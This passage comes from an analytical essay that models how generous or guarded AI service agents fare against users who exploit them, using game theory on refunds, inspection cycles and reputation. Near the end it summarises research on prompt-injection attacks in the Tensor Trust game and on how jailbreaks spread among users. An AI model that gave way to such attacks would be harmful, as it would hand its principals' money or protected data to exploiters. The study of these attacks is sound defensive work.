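| 0.2 | 12.5% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 75% |
| 2/3 (the ceiling) | 100% |

A player whose generosity is at the ceiling gives a lone partner no reason to exploit it, but a population of such players has no resistance to defectors, because even a few defectors do as well as everyone else. Similarly, a company that was as lenient as it could be without giving a single rational customer a reason to exploit it would have no safety margin if exploiters became more common.

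Shorter relationships also raise the threshold, because a GTFT player always gives a defector the first round free. The formula still works if 1 − δ + δq takes the place of q. For q = 1/3, the required share rises from 25% in an endless game to 33% at δ = 0.9, and to 100% at δ = 0.5. (The formula assumes that everyone plays both roles and learns from everyone else, so it doesn't give the share of honest customers a shop needs.)

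In a small population, a rare strategy can by chance become common enough for selection to favor it. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, describe this threshold as an invasion barrier that several cooperators have to overcome together. If a single tit-for-tat player joins a population of 100 that otherwise always defects, its strategy has a 1.3% chance of eventually taking over, according to *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016). A strategy that made no difference to payoffs would have a 1% chance, so selection helps tit-for-tat only slightly.

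### Extortion and generosity

Always defecting is a crude way to exploit people. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can do something subtler and force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the partner does. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies. If the player earns π and the partner earns π′, the relationship is

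π′ − κ = χ(π − κ),

where the player chooses κ and χ within certain limits. The choice of κ separates extortion from generosity.

An extortioner sets κ to 0, the payoff for mutual defection, while a generous player sets it to b − c, the payoff for mutual cooperation. With χ = 1/2, an extortioner always earns twice as much as its partner. The partner can raise its own payoff by cooperating more, but this raises the extortioner's payoff by twice as much. A generous player with the same χ falls short of b − c by twice as much as its partner does.

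In the donation game, GTFT below the ceiling is a generous strategy. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/3, when a partner earns 3 points less than steady cooperation would give, the GTFT player earns 7 points less. Still, Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies of this kind beat extortion in all but the smallest populations.

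The reason is visible in the payoffs when each type uses χ = 1/2.

| | Against a generous player | Against an extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous player earns** | 2 | 0.67 |
| **Extortioner earns** | 1.33 | 0 |

An extortioner outscores a generous player in every match between them. In a population of two, the players meet only each other, so extortion spreads. In a large population, each type also meets its own kind, and extortioners earn nothing from one another. In each column of the table, a generous player earns more than an extortioner does against the same type of opponent. With these payoffs, the two types tie in a population of three, and generous players are ahead in any population of four or more.

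Stewart and Plotkin also asked which generous strategies could resist any newcomer, including one that exploits them but cooperates with its own kind. They counted a strategy as robust if selection never gave a single newcomer more than the 1/N chance of taking over that it would have by luck in a population of N. When selection is weak, a generous zero-determinant strategy passes if χ is below 1 and

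χ ≥ (N + 1) / (2N − 1).

For GTFT in the running example, this limits the forgiveness rate as follows.

| Population size N | Smallest robust χ | Highest robust forgiveness rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | none |
| 3 | 0.80 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.51 | 28% |
| Very large | 0.50 | 29% |

Even in a very large population, the limit is less than half the 67% ceiling that deters a lone exploiter. Exploiters who cooperate with each other are harder to keep out than those who betray each other.

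In simulations with 100 players, populations that began with extortion moved toward generosity. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every strategy that depends only on the previous round, large populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than expected by chance.

Extortion does better when players learn in a different way. *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (2014) placed players on a network and found that extortioners never survived if players copied more successful neighbours. They could survive if each player instead chose the best reply to its current neighbours. A company that tunes its agent against its own customers is arguably closer to a best-reply player than to an imitator, so the result for imitators may make generosity look safer than it is. (How people respond to extortionate programs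 is a separate question, and one for experiments.)

### How cooperation collapses

In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (2005), Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak modelled a finite population in which each member played always defect, tit-for-tat or always cooperate. The population cycled from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection.

Once the defectors are gone, unconditional cooperators spread through neutral drift, helped by feuds that tit-for-tat players start with each other by accident. Defectors return when too few players are left who retaliate against them.

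Of the three strategies, only always defect is strictly the best reply to itself, so theory for very large populations without random change would predict defection. In the simulated cycles, each period of cooperation eventually ended, but the population could still spend almost all of its time playing tit-for-tat.

A collapse is worse when fewer strict players, such as those using tit-for-tat, remain at its start. Suppose a population has four unconditional cooperators for every tit-for-tat player, with benefit b = 3, cost c = 1 and long relationships. A few defectors arrive and earn 2.4 per round, while everyone else earns about 2. As the defectors multiply, the unconditional cooperators lose the most. Once there are fewer than two of them for every tit-for-tat player, tit-for-tat earns more than defecting, and the invasion reverses.

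Suppose instead that every player uses GTFT with a forgiveness rate of 0.8. These players are no more lenient on average than the mixed population, and defectors again earn 2.4. But there are no strict players to take over when the lenient ones decline, so defection spreads through the whole population.

### Large populations with many new strategies

Most earlier simulations suggested that cooperation needs a low cost-to-benefit ratio. They usually had about 100 players and few mutations, in which a player tries a random new strategy instead of copying someone. Nowak's August 2026 paper shows that much larger populations with more mutation can sustain cooperation even when the cost of helping is almost as high as the benefit.

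Nowak ran long simulations of strategies that remembered one round, with a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.95, meaning a player pays 95 cents to give someone a dollar. In the runs compared here, the intensity of selection β was 100. A population of 1,000 cooperated at a high level more than 90% of the time at mutation rates from about 0.03% to 4% of players per generation. In a population of 100, high cooperation was much less common and peaked at a mutation rate of about 1.4%.

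When strategies remembered two rounds and the cost-to-benefit ratio was 20/21, the median cooperation rate was 54% in a population of 100, 97% in one of 1,000 and 99% in one of 10,000. With one-round memory, a ratio of 0.99 and β = 10, cooperation failed completely in populations below about 2,500 and reached about 91% in the largest population, 100,000. In some simulations, cooperation stayed high up to a ratio of 0.997 but had almost vanished by 0.998.

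Mutation helps partly by shortening periods of defection, which can't end until a strategy like tit-for-tat appears by chance. At β = 10, those periods lasted on the order of 100,000 generations when mutation was rare, but only a few hundred when about 0.5% of players mutated in each generation.

In large populations, mutation can also make periods of cooperation last longer. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 0.03%, these periods lasted about 50,000 generations, roughly 2.5 times as long as with very rare mutation. With 100 players, more mutation only shortened them. Nowak attributes the benefit in large populations to mutation maintaining a diverse community of strategies, which slows the drift toward unconditional cooperation. Part of the reason may be that a steady supply of exploiters keeps strictness useful. If 1% of partners always defect, an unconditional cooperator loses 0.01c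 per round that a tit-for-tat player saves. Selection acts on such a small advantage more reliably in a large population, where chance matters less.

These populations cooperated almost all the time, but they were not necessarily very forgiving. At a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.95, a GTFT player can forgive at most 5% of defections without inviting exploitation, and at 0.99 it can forgive at most 1%. Mistakes therefore have to be rare. Nowak's standard error rate was one in 10,000, and some games lost part of their cooperation when it rose to about one in 100. At a ratio of 0.99, an execution error rate of 1% would rule out cooperation entirely, according to the formula for strategies that respond only to a partner's last move.

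The results have other limits:

- **Relationships were very long.** Nowak's main simulations used endless games, and the version with an end had a 0.1% chance of stopping after each round. If a relationship lasts ten rounds on average, δ is only 0.9, and no population size can sustain cooperation at a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.95.
- **Selection could be too strong.** With β at 10,000, a population of 100 cooperated at a high level at most about 15% of the time, because players copied success so reliably that they rarely escaped from defection. A population of 1,000 still cooperated, but only in a narrow range of mutation rates.
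- **New strategies leaned toward extremes.** Each probability in a new strategy had a one-in-three chance of being almost 0 and a one-in-three chance of being almost 1. When Nowak drew the probabilities evenly instead, many games stayed at low payoffs. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) lists an unbiased set of strategies among its principles for simulations, so this choice needs a justification. Nowak's is that the most important strategies, including tit-for-tat, lie near those extremes.

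### Large and varied populations when there are few AI models

A population of 1,000 in Nowak's simulations has 1,000 players who revise their strategies separately. Counted the same way, millions of AI agents could be a small population. If 10,000 shops used one model with the same default instructions, their agents would count as one player. If each shop set its own refund limit and revised it in response to its own losses, the population would be closer to 10,000, even though the shops shared one model.

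The number of companies building models may therefore matter less than who decides how forgiving the agents are. Shops add to the variety when they try different limits instead of all keeping the supplier's default, especially if some shops are strict enough to do well when exploiters become common.

Nowak points to two earlier studies in which smaller or more restricted changes in strategy led to less cooperation. In Nowak's own simulations, new strategies could jump from one extreme to another, but companies often adjust a policy a little at a time. If companies all switch to whatever policy earned the most last quarter, selection among them may come close to the very strong selection that trapped the simulated populations in defection.

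One advantage of a market with few models is that someone can deliberately keep forgiveness below the ceiling. Neutral drift requires many unsupervised revisions, but a developer who tests each new version against simulated exploiters can reject one that has become too lenient, even if it has done equally well with real customers.

Without such tests, the developer may get no warning that an agent is becoming too forgiving. If exploiters are rare, raising the agent's forgiveness rate from 30% to 70% barely reduces its payoff and avoids some quarrels with honest customers, so retraining on recent results could favour the higher rate. In the running example, that rate exceeds the 67% ceiling for an endless game, but the losses would appear only after users began to exploit the agent. These simulations suggest that agents could first become too generous and then face a sudden rise in exploitation,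 rather than becoming steadily less generous as the drift argument predicts.

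## Models of unequal players: cheap generosity and unequal power

Most of the models so far gave both players the same benefit b and cost c. An AI agent and a user differ in what they give, what they gain and what they can do to each other, so each has its own cost-to-benefit ratio. Nowak points out that in the ordinary donation game, no strategy, however long its memory, can make cooperation worthwhile once c equals b. When the players are unequal, cost may equal benefit for one of them while staying far below it for the other.

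### The user's ratio sets the ceiling

Let c_u be the gain a user gives up by not exploiting the agent, and b_u the value to the user of the agent's help next time. If the user returns, honest conduct now raises the chance of that help from q to p. The user therefore has no reason to exploit the agent as long as

δ(p − q) ≥ c_u/b_u.

The principal's costs don't appear in this condition. They only decide whether the principal can afford the exploitation that remains.

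Suppose a false claim would gain a user $20, lenient service next time would be worth $50, and the user has an 80% chance of returning. On average, lenient service next time is therefore worth 0.8 × $50 = $40. If the agent uses GTFT and forgives a false claim with probability q, lying costs the user an average of (1 − q) × $40. This loss is at least as large as the $20 gain only if q is 0.5 or less, so the agent can forgive at most half the time.

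The ceiling falls as the claim gets bigger.

| Value of the false claim to the user | Highest forgiveness rate |
|---|---|
| $4 | 90% |
| $10 | 75% |
| $20 | 50% |
| $40 | 0% |
| More than $40 | none |

An agent that forgives half of all false claims, whatever their size, deters small ones but encourages large ones. Deterring large claims takes a heavier penalty than a single refusal. An honest user with an 80% chance of returning each time can expect four more dealings, worth $200 in total, so threatening to close the account permanently can deter false claims of up to $200.

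A user can again earn more by cheating sometimes than by cheating always. If the agent forgives 60% of the time, an honest user gets $250 on average over the whole relationship, a user who always lies gets $238, and one who lies every other time gets $261. Lesigang and colleagues' shortcut of checking only the two extremes, always cheating and never cheating, doesn't work here because a false claim earns money only if the agent accepts it.

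### When tolerating false claims is cheaper than policing them

A claim worth $20 to the user may cost the shop only $8, the price it pays for a replacement cup. At the industry's estimated 9% fraud rate for US returns, paying every claim would lose the shop an average of 72 cents per claim to fraud. Checking every claim at $1 each would cost more than that, even if the checks were perfect. Tolerating false claims is cheaper until 12.5% of claims are false.

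But a shop that can deter people doesn't have to check everyone. The table assumes that checks cost $1 and are always correct, and that users know the policy, respond to it and return under the same name. In the last two rows, the shop checks claims after paying them.

| Policy | Cost of checks per claim | Tolerating is cheaper if the share of false claims is below |
|---|---|---|
| Check every claim and refuse the false ones | $1.00 | 12.5% |
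| Check half, and refuse the next service to anyone caught | $0.50 | 6.25% |
| Check a tenth, and close the account of anyone caught | $0.10 | 1.25% |

Closing accounts looks like a bargain here mainly because the table leaves out false positives, honest users wrongly judged to be exploiters.

Cheap help can also survive without deterrence. The agent's later actions can't influence a tourist who will never come back, but if refusing a claim usually starts a dispute that takes $10 of staff time, paying $8 is cheaper even when every claim is false. The same is true of much of what AI agents do, such as answering questions, because it costs the principal very little each time. The drift argument is weak in these cases, because the losses give a principal hardly any reason to change its policy.

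That comparison of $8 with $10 assumes that paying one claim doesn't attract more. A person using software could file 5,000 false claims in an evening, which would cost the shop $40,000 if its agent paid them all. A limit on unchecked claims per account would help, unless new accounts are easy to open.

Help that costs the principal little can be expensive for someone else. A marketplace's agent may refund buyers with the sellers' money, at no cost to the marketplace. An agent can reset a password for an impostor in a few seconds, and the account's owner may lose their savings. If each false claim did $92 of harm to other people on top of the shop's $8 loss, checking every claim would be worthwhile once 1% were false, but a shop that counted only its own losses wouldn't start checking until 12.5% were false.

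### Unequal stakes in theory and experiment

In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues used a repeated public goods game to work out when unequal players can sustain cooperation. In the two-player version, each player receives an endowment every round and decides how much of it to put into a shared pot. The game multiplies each contribution by that player's productivity r, between 1 and 2, and splits the pot equally. Each token contributed therefore gives each player r/2 tokens, so the contributor loses 1 − r/2 overall.

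They prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium only if each player's cost of contributing fully is at most δ times the benefit that player gets from the partner's full contribution. This is the condition above for an agent that always rewards cooperation and never forgives. The condition fails whenever one player holds nearly all the resources, because the other has too little to offer.

Hauser and colleagues then tested five combinations on 436 people online. Each pair shared 100 tokens per round for at least 20 rounds. The table also lists the lowest δ that satisfies the condition for both players.

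| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest δ for full cooperation | Share contributed | Gain over endowments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
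| Misaligned inequality | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | impossible | 45.5% | 23.1% |

Under misaligned inequality, the richer player loses 26.25 tokens by contributing everything and can gain at most 23.75 from the partner's contribution, so no threat can make full cooperation worthwhile for the richer player. In the experiment, the richer players contributed 40% of their endowments and the poorer ones 63%. The richer players ended up with 79.5 tokens per round and the poorer ones with 43.5.

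When players differ only in their endowments, full cooperation is possible in theory, but only if they respond harshly to defection. The richer player gains 15 tokens by withholding a full contribution once. If both players use win-stay, lose-shift, they return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection, in which the richer player loses only 5 tokens. Forgiveness that works between equals can therefore fail to deter a partner with little to lose. A large company often has little to lose from the departure of one user. That user can do little to deter the company from being stingy, though the company's agent may be able to deter the user from cheating.

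Hauser and colleagues also changed how simulated players learn. Each player compares its own payoff with what a randomly chosen alternative strategy would have earned it. In the usual models, players copy whoever earns more, but a strategy that suits a rich player may be bad for a poor one. Comparing alternatives is also closer to how a shop would revise its agent's policy, since the shop can't learn how to treat customers by copying them.

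Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated the comparison in person, with more than 1,600 participants and 16 treatments. When rewards rose in proportion to contributions, unequal endowments that matched productivity again produced the largest gain. Unequal endowments reduced total payoffs, whether or not they matched productivity, when a group had to reach a threshold to earn any reward. Refunds and repeat purchases are probably closer to the proportional game, because each refund or purchase has some value by itself.

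### What one side can enforce alone

Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, give exact conditions under which one player can fix the relationship between both players' payoffs, as extortioners do, and apply them to an unequal donation game. Player X gives up 1 point to give Y 3, and Y gives up 1 point to give X 2, so mutual cooperation earns X 1 point per round and Y 2.

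By their formula, X can force equal payoffs if δ is at least 0.75. They call a split fair if it is proportional to the payoffs from mutual cooperation, and forcing that split is possible only as the game becomes endless. Y can't force equal payoffs at all, because X's help changes the gap between the two payoffs by 4 points and Y's by only 3, so Y can't offset everything X might do.

This power is of little use to a generous agent because a player who must never end up behind can't be the first to cooperate, just as in the symmetric game.

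### When only one side can punish or leave

The side with more power may become the exploiter. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), students played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups where one "double player" dealt separately with two others. In some groups, the double player could replace one of the two with a waiting substitute every ten rounds.

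With this power, 13 of 29 double players became extortioners, meaning they cooperated clearly less than their partners but still made it worthwhile for their partners to cooperate. Without it, only 1 of 17 did. The extortioners cooperated in 37% of rounds and their partners in 59%. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1, while the other double players with the same power earned 22.1.

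A company that can close accounts has a similar power over users who have few alternatives, so its agent could become less generous even if no one exploited it. How much the company would gain depends on whether people tolerate this. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) found that extortioners beat each of their human opponents but earned less than generous players, because people refused to cooperate fully with them. But in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Both conditions could hold for an agent that openly identifies itself as AI and serves regular customers.

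*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 120 people could pay one unit to punish a partner. This took four units from the partner if the punisher was "strong" and one if the punisher was "weak". Players who had defected were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated, and adding punishment brought no further benefit. However, players chose when to cooperate, so the partners who did so may have differed in other ways. Only players with strong partners retaliated after being punished. In a follow-up, *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, strong players targeted weak partners, while weak players were less willing to punish strong ones.

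Sometimes only one side can cheat, and the other side's only defence is to end the encounter. Johnstone and Bshary's *Mutualism, market effects and partner control* gives the example of the cleaner wrasse, a fish that eats parasites off larger fish but sometimes bites their healthy tissue instead. Johnstone's *From parasitism to mutualism* (2002) presents a model in which selection can favour less exploitation as victims become better able to end an encounter. Johnstone and Bshary add that the effect of threatening to leave depends on how easily each side can find a new partner. An agent that ends a chat with a dishonest user has little effect if the user can open another one a minute later, and a user who switches providers has little effect on a company with plenty of other customers.

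### When each side knows different things

The agent may know the shop's rules and the user's purchase history, but only the user knows whether the cup really arrived cracked. A false claim can affect later treatment only if the shop finds out about it. Suppose a review after payment identifies a share d of false claims and wrongly flags a share h of honest ones, and the agent forgives flagged users with probability q. The user's condition becomes

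δ(d − h)(1 − q) ≥ c_u/b_u.

In the $20 example, a review that catches 80% of false claims and flags 5% of honest ones lowers the ceiling on forgiveness from 50% to 33%. If it catches only 60% of false claims, the ceiling is 9%. If it catches fewer than 55%, users gain by lying even when the agent refuses the next service to everyone flagged, and refusing service more often only hurts the honest users it flags. The shop would then do better to improve its evidence or make false claims less valuable, for example by offering repairs instead of refunds.

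Missing information can also distort judgements about who is cooperating. Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2019) report that, in the words of their title, "invisible inequality leads to punishing the poor and rewarding the rich". An agent that judged customers by how much they spend, without knowing what they could afford, might make the same mistake.

Users rarely know the agent's forgiveness rate, so deterrence depends on what they believe it is. If a company keeps a lenient policy quiet, honest users may behave as though it were strict. If a video then shows thousands of people how to get refunds, those viewers may expect every false claim to succeed, and the company would have to refuse many such claims before that belief changed.

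## Models in which exploiting spreads among users

A user who learns a refund trick from a video can change strategy without having dealt with the agent. A model of such changes needs two populations, users who are honest or exploitative and agents that are generous or guarded. A generous agent pays claims on trust, while a guarded agent checks each claim before paying. Users copy other users, and principals copy other principals. Users never become agents, so exploiters can't replace generous players in a shared population, the way defectors could in the earlier simulations.

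### The break-even share of exploiters

Users benefit from exploiting agents when most agents are generous. When many users do this, agents do better if they guard against exploitation. This is frequency dependence, in which a strategy's success depends on how common other strategies are.

Let g be what a principal gains by being generous instead of guarded toward an honest user, and let l be what it loses by being generous instead of guarded toward an exploiter. If a share x of users exploit, generosity earns more on average when (1 − x)g > xl, which means

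x < g/(g + l).

In the last section's example, a check costs the shop $1 and paying a false claim costs it $8, so l is $8 − $1 = $7. If delaying an honest customer also costs the shop 75 cents in goodwill, g is $1.75. With one claim per user, the break-even share is 1.75/8.75, or 20%, up from 12.5% without the lost goodwill.

| Cost of paying a false claim | l | Break-even share of exploiters |
|---|---|---|
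| $80 | $79 | 2.2% |
| $36 | $35 | 4.8% |
| $8 | $7 | 20% |
| $4.50 | $3.50 | 33% |

At the estimated 9% fraud rate for US returns, a shop that loses $8 on each false claim should be generous, and a shop that loses $36 should be guarded. The second shop could make generosity worthwhile by capping what its agent may pay without a check. A cap that lowered its loss from $36 to $8 would raise its break-even share from 4.8% to 20%. The gain would be smaller if many honest customers had claims above the cap, because they would still have to wait.

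### Why the two sides cycle

Users have a break-even point too. Let w be what a user gains by exploiting a generous agent, and k what the user loses by trying to exploit a guarded one, both compared with being honest. A user does better on average by exploiting as long as the share of guarded agents, y, is below w/(w + k). If w and k are both $20, the break-even share is one half.

If every agent starts out generous, users gain by exploiting them, so exploiting spreads. Once more than 20% of users exploit, principals do better with guarded agents. When more than half the agents are guarded, exploiting loses money and users go back to being honest. The share of exploiters then falls below 20%, and principals again do better with generous agents.

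Game theorists call this an inspection game. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) describes the same loop between drivers who may speed and police who may patrol. If each side sticks to one choice, one side would always do better by switching. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each side dividing its choices in proportions that leave the other indifferent between its options. In the refund example, 20% of users exploit and half the agents are guarded.

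Populations that copy success don't settle at this point. With both populations adjusting at the same speed, the equations that Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, derive for imitation become

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[w − (w + k)y]

dy/dt = y(1 − y)[(g + l)x − g].

The shares of exploiters and guarded agents move around the equilibrium in a closed loop. The guarded share ends each loop where it began, so the advantage of guarding at some times must balance its disadvantage at others. The share of exploiters therefore averages exactly g/(g + l) over a loop, however wide the loop is.

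The loops can be very wide. If the refund example starts with 2% exploiters and half the agents guarded, exploiters rise to about 58% of users before falling back to 2%. Someone who watched only while agents were becoming guarded would see the steady loss of generosity that the drift argument predicts. In this model, the loss reverses once enough users have stopped exploiting.

The reversal requires principals to notice that exploiters have left. An agent that checks claims will then find fewer false ones, but an agent that refuses doubtful claims without checking them learns nothing about how many were honest.

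### Whose payoffs decide what

At equilibrium, the share of exploiters, g/(g + l), depends only on the principal's payoffs, while the share of generous agents, k/(w + k), depends only on the users' payoffs.

| Change to the refund example | Users who exploit | Agents that are generous |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 50% |
| A failed attempt costs the user $60 instead of $20 | 20% | 75% |
| A successful attempt earns the user $10 instead of $20 | 20% | 67% |
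| l falls from $7 to $3.50 | 33% | 50% |
| A cap on refunds halves both w and l | 33% | 67% |

Tsebelis proved that the odd result in the second row holds for penalties in general. A higher penalty leaves the rate of violations unchanged and lowers the rate of enforcement. Users exploit less at first, but principals respond by checking less, which makes exploiting attractive again. Severe penalties for exploiters therefore eventually make agents more generous, while users exploit as often as before.

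The cap in the last row also makes agents more generous, though exploiters become more common. Each exploiter takes less, so a generous agent's average loss per claim falls from $1.60 to $1.50. A company that judged the cap by the number of exploiters would think it had failed.

People in laboratory experiments only partly follow this theory. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, report experiments with 196 people. Half could steal 5 points from one another. The other half could each pay 5 points to inspect one potential thief, and earned 10 for catching a theft. The penalty for theft was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. In theory, the higher penalty should have left theft at 50% and cut inspections from 83% to 20%. In the experiments, inspections fell by less, and theft also fell.

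In a later experiment with 200 people, Rauhut (2015, *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*) changed the inspectors' payoffs instead. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also led to more inspections, which the theory does not predict. People evidently respond to their own payoffs as well as to their opponents' behaviour. Penalties for exploiting an AI agent would probably discourage some users, at least until principals relaxed their checks.

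### How fast exploits spread and repairs follow

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models one inspector and a large population. People who comply meet people who violate and may copy them if the violators have done better. These meetings happen more often as violators become more common, so a profitable technique spreads slowly at first and then quickly.

Suppose one user in a thousand knows a technique that works on a shop's agent, and the ratio of exploiters to honest users doubles every day. Exploiters reach the 20% break-even share after eight days. A repair on day four would stop them at 1.6%. While exploiters are rare, each day of delay roughly doubles the number the shop faces, so the shop can gain more by repairing quickly than by being stricter with everyone.

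A shared AI model speeds up both the spread of exploitation and the recovery from it. A technique that works on one copy of the model will often work on the copies in thousands of other shops, whereas a trick that works on one human shopkeeper may fail on the next. One published description can reach many users at once, without anyone having to meet an exploiter. But a single release can also repair every copy, while human shopkeepers would each have to learn about the trick. The damage depends on whether the technique spreads widely before the repair is released.

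The best measurements of spread and repair come from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players wrote instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account and tried to break into each other's accounts. Players could read every attack on their own account. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had succeeded against them and 0.7% of those that had failed. They reused 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached them. This fits the assumption that people copy successful strategies.

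Over two weeks, 81% of the copying happened on the first day. Repairs were even faster among players who returned within a week of a break-in.

| Time since the break-in | Changed their defence | Used the attack on others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 32% | 15% |
| 24 hours | 62% | 37% |
| 7 days | 78% | 45% |

But the owner came back that soon after only 27% of break-ins, so most accounts stayed as they were. The repairs were also incomplete, since closely related attacks still succeeded 22% of the time after a change, down from 52% before it. Their success against other players hardly changed. A central repair would not depend on owners coming back, except where principals run an old version of the model or have written the faulty instructions themselves.

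Chen and colleagues also found that players who were already attacking others did most of the copying. Among players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week, a successful attack raised the chance of reuse by 17.4 percentage points compared with a failed one. Among those who had made none, the increase was 0.4 points. Only 2.4% of all attackers had received an attack before making their first. In the game, a published technique mainly gave existing exploiters a better tool, rather than turning honest users into exploiters as it does in the two-population model. But the game rewarded attacks and had no honest customers, so it can't show how many people would try a refund trick after hearing that it works.

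Copying a technique doesn't seem to require much skill. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared the complexity of jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's refusals) from specialised communities and general-purpose platforms, and found mostly negligible or small differences. Older records show that sharing can be abrupt. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on a public website to track when techniques went "viral" during 2023. Its simulation assumes that novices choose the popular techniques, which is plausible but was not measured.

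People also exploit agents for reasons other than money. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, found that many people jailbreak to explore boundaries, for entertainment or to get information that the chatbot refuses to give. Each reason applied to between 16% and 19% of the men. For people who exploit an agent for fun, w shrinks as the novelty fades. This seems to have happened when Anthropic's staff tired of pressing Claudius, an AI shopkeeper. Exploiting can then decline even if the agent stays generous.

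### Designers who look ahead

A company that has been through one loop can predict the next and may decide to stay guarded. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) models this kind of planning with one long-lived inspector facing a population of short-sighted potential offenders.

In the refund example, a company that looks ahead has little reason to return to generosity. At the mixed equilibrium, checks, lost goodwill and false claims together cost the shop $1.60 per claim. If every agent stayed guarded permanently, users would stop exploiting and the cost would be $1.75. The extra 15 cents is a modest price for avoiding a wave in which 58% of claims are false and a generous agent loses $4.64 per claim. However, honest customers would face checks permanently because of exploiters who had already gone.

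Two sides can also stay guarded because each expects the worst of the other. Achim and Knoepfle (2025), in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, study a relationship like that between an aid donor and a recipient. The recipient must make an effort to stay eligible, and the donor can check eligibility only through costly inspections. Although both plan ahead, trust and oversight move in cycles. When trust is high, the recipient makes less effort, and trust declines until the donor starts to inspect at random.

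Once trust is low, either the recipient makes a full effort until a scheduled inspection restores trust, or it stops trying because it expects no further inspection. In the second case, the donor has no reason to inspect again and the relationship ends. Similarly, a customer blacklisted by a shop gains nothing from honesty if the shop will never look at the account again. Achim and Knoepfle show that letting the recipient report its own recovery can help at this stage. A shop, for example, could let blacklisted customers ask for a review.

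They also find that cheaper inspections can do harm. If the donor inspects too often, the relationship becomes less valuable to the recipient, who then has less reason to make an effort. AI makes checking claims cheap, so a company might check so often that good standing is no longer worth keeping to the people being checked.

Guardedness is more likely to last when there are few decision-makers. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, players only copied one another, so a strategy that nobody used could never return. When there were very few inspectors and violators started above the break-even share, all the inspectors tended to end up inspecting, and violations died out. When violators started below that share, inspectors tended to stop inspecting altogether, and violations took over. If a few AI developers copied one another after a wave of exploitation, they could all become guarded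 and leave no generous agent to imitate. One developer running a generous trial would be enough to bring the strategy back.

A company that can commit to a rate of checking can do better than either the cycle or permanent guarding. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that in a game with a limited number of inspections, an inspector who can commit to the equilibrium mix keeps the other player acting legally for as long as inspections remain. In the refund example, the company could make exploiting unprofitable by credibly announcing random checks on slightly more than half of all claims, at a cost of about 88 cents per claim. If a failed attempt cost the user $60, checking just over a quarter would be enough, at about 44 cents per claim.

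A harsher penalty allows more generosity without more exploitation if the agent is committed to a set rate of checking. However, the checks find almost nothing when the policy works, so it is tempting to stop them. A principal can write the rate into the agent's software, but retraining that scores each check by what it finds would teach the agent to stop checking, and the cycle would begin again.

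## Models of reputation: when helping the deserving pays

A user who cheats a shop and never goes back may still lose something if other shops hear about it. Indirect reciprocity, in which third parties reward people with a good reputation, could then deter cheating even when no agent meets the same user twice.

### How often reputations must be known

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) sets out the standard model. In each round of a one-sided donation game, a player meets a stranger and is equally likely to be the one who can help or the one who needs help. Players who helped at their last opportunity have a good image, and players who refused have a bad one. Discriminators help everyone except players they know to have a bad image. They help players whose image they don't know because discriminators who do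 this do better than those who don't, if indirect reciprocity works at all.

Suppose everyone else is a discriminator and knows a given player's image with probability r. Helping costs that player c now and earns an image that lasts until the next chance to help. In a long series of rounds, the player will need help once, on average, before then. A good image brings b on that occasion, while a bad one brings nothing if the other player knows about it. Helping therefore pays if rb > c, or

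r > c/b.

If helping gives the recipient b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the helper, players must know more than a third of the others' reputations. They must also live long enough to benefit from a good image. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, the average number of rounds must exceed (rb + c)/(rb − c), where r is the fraction of reputations known.

| Chance of knowing a reputation | Average number of rounds needed |
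|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 75% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 40% | 11 |
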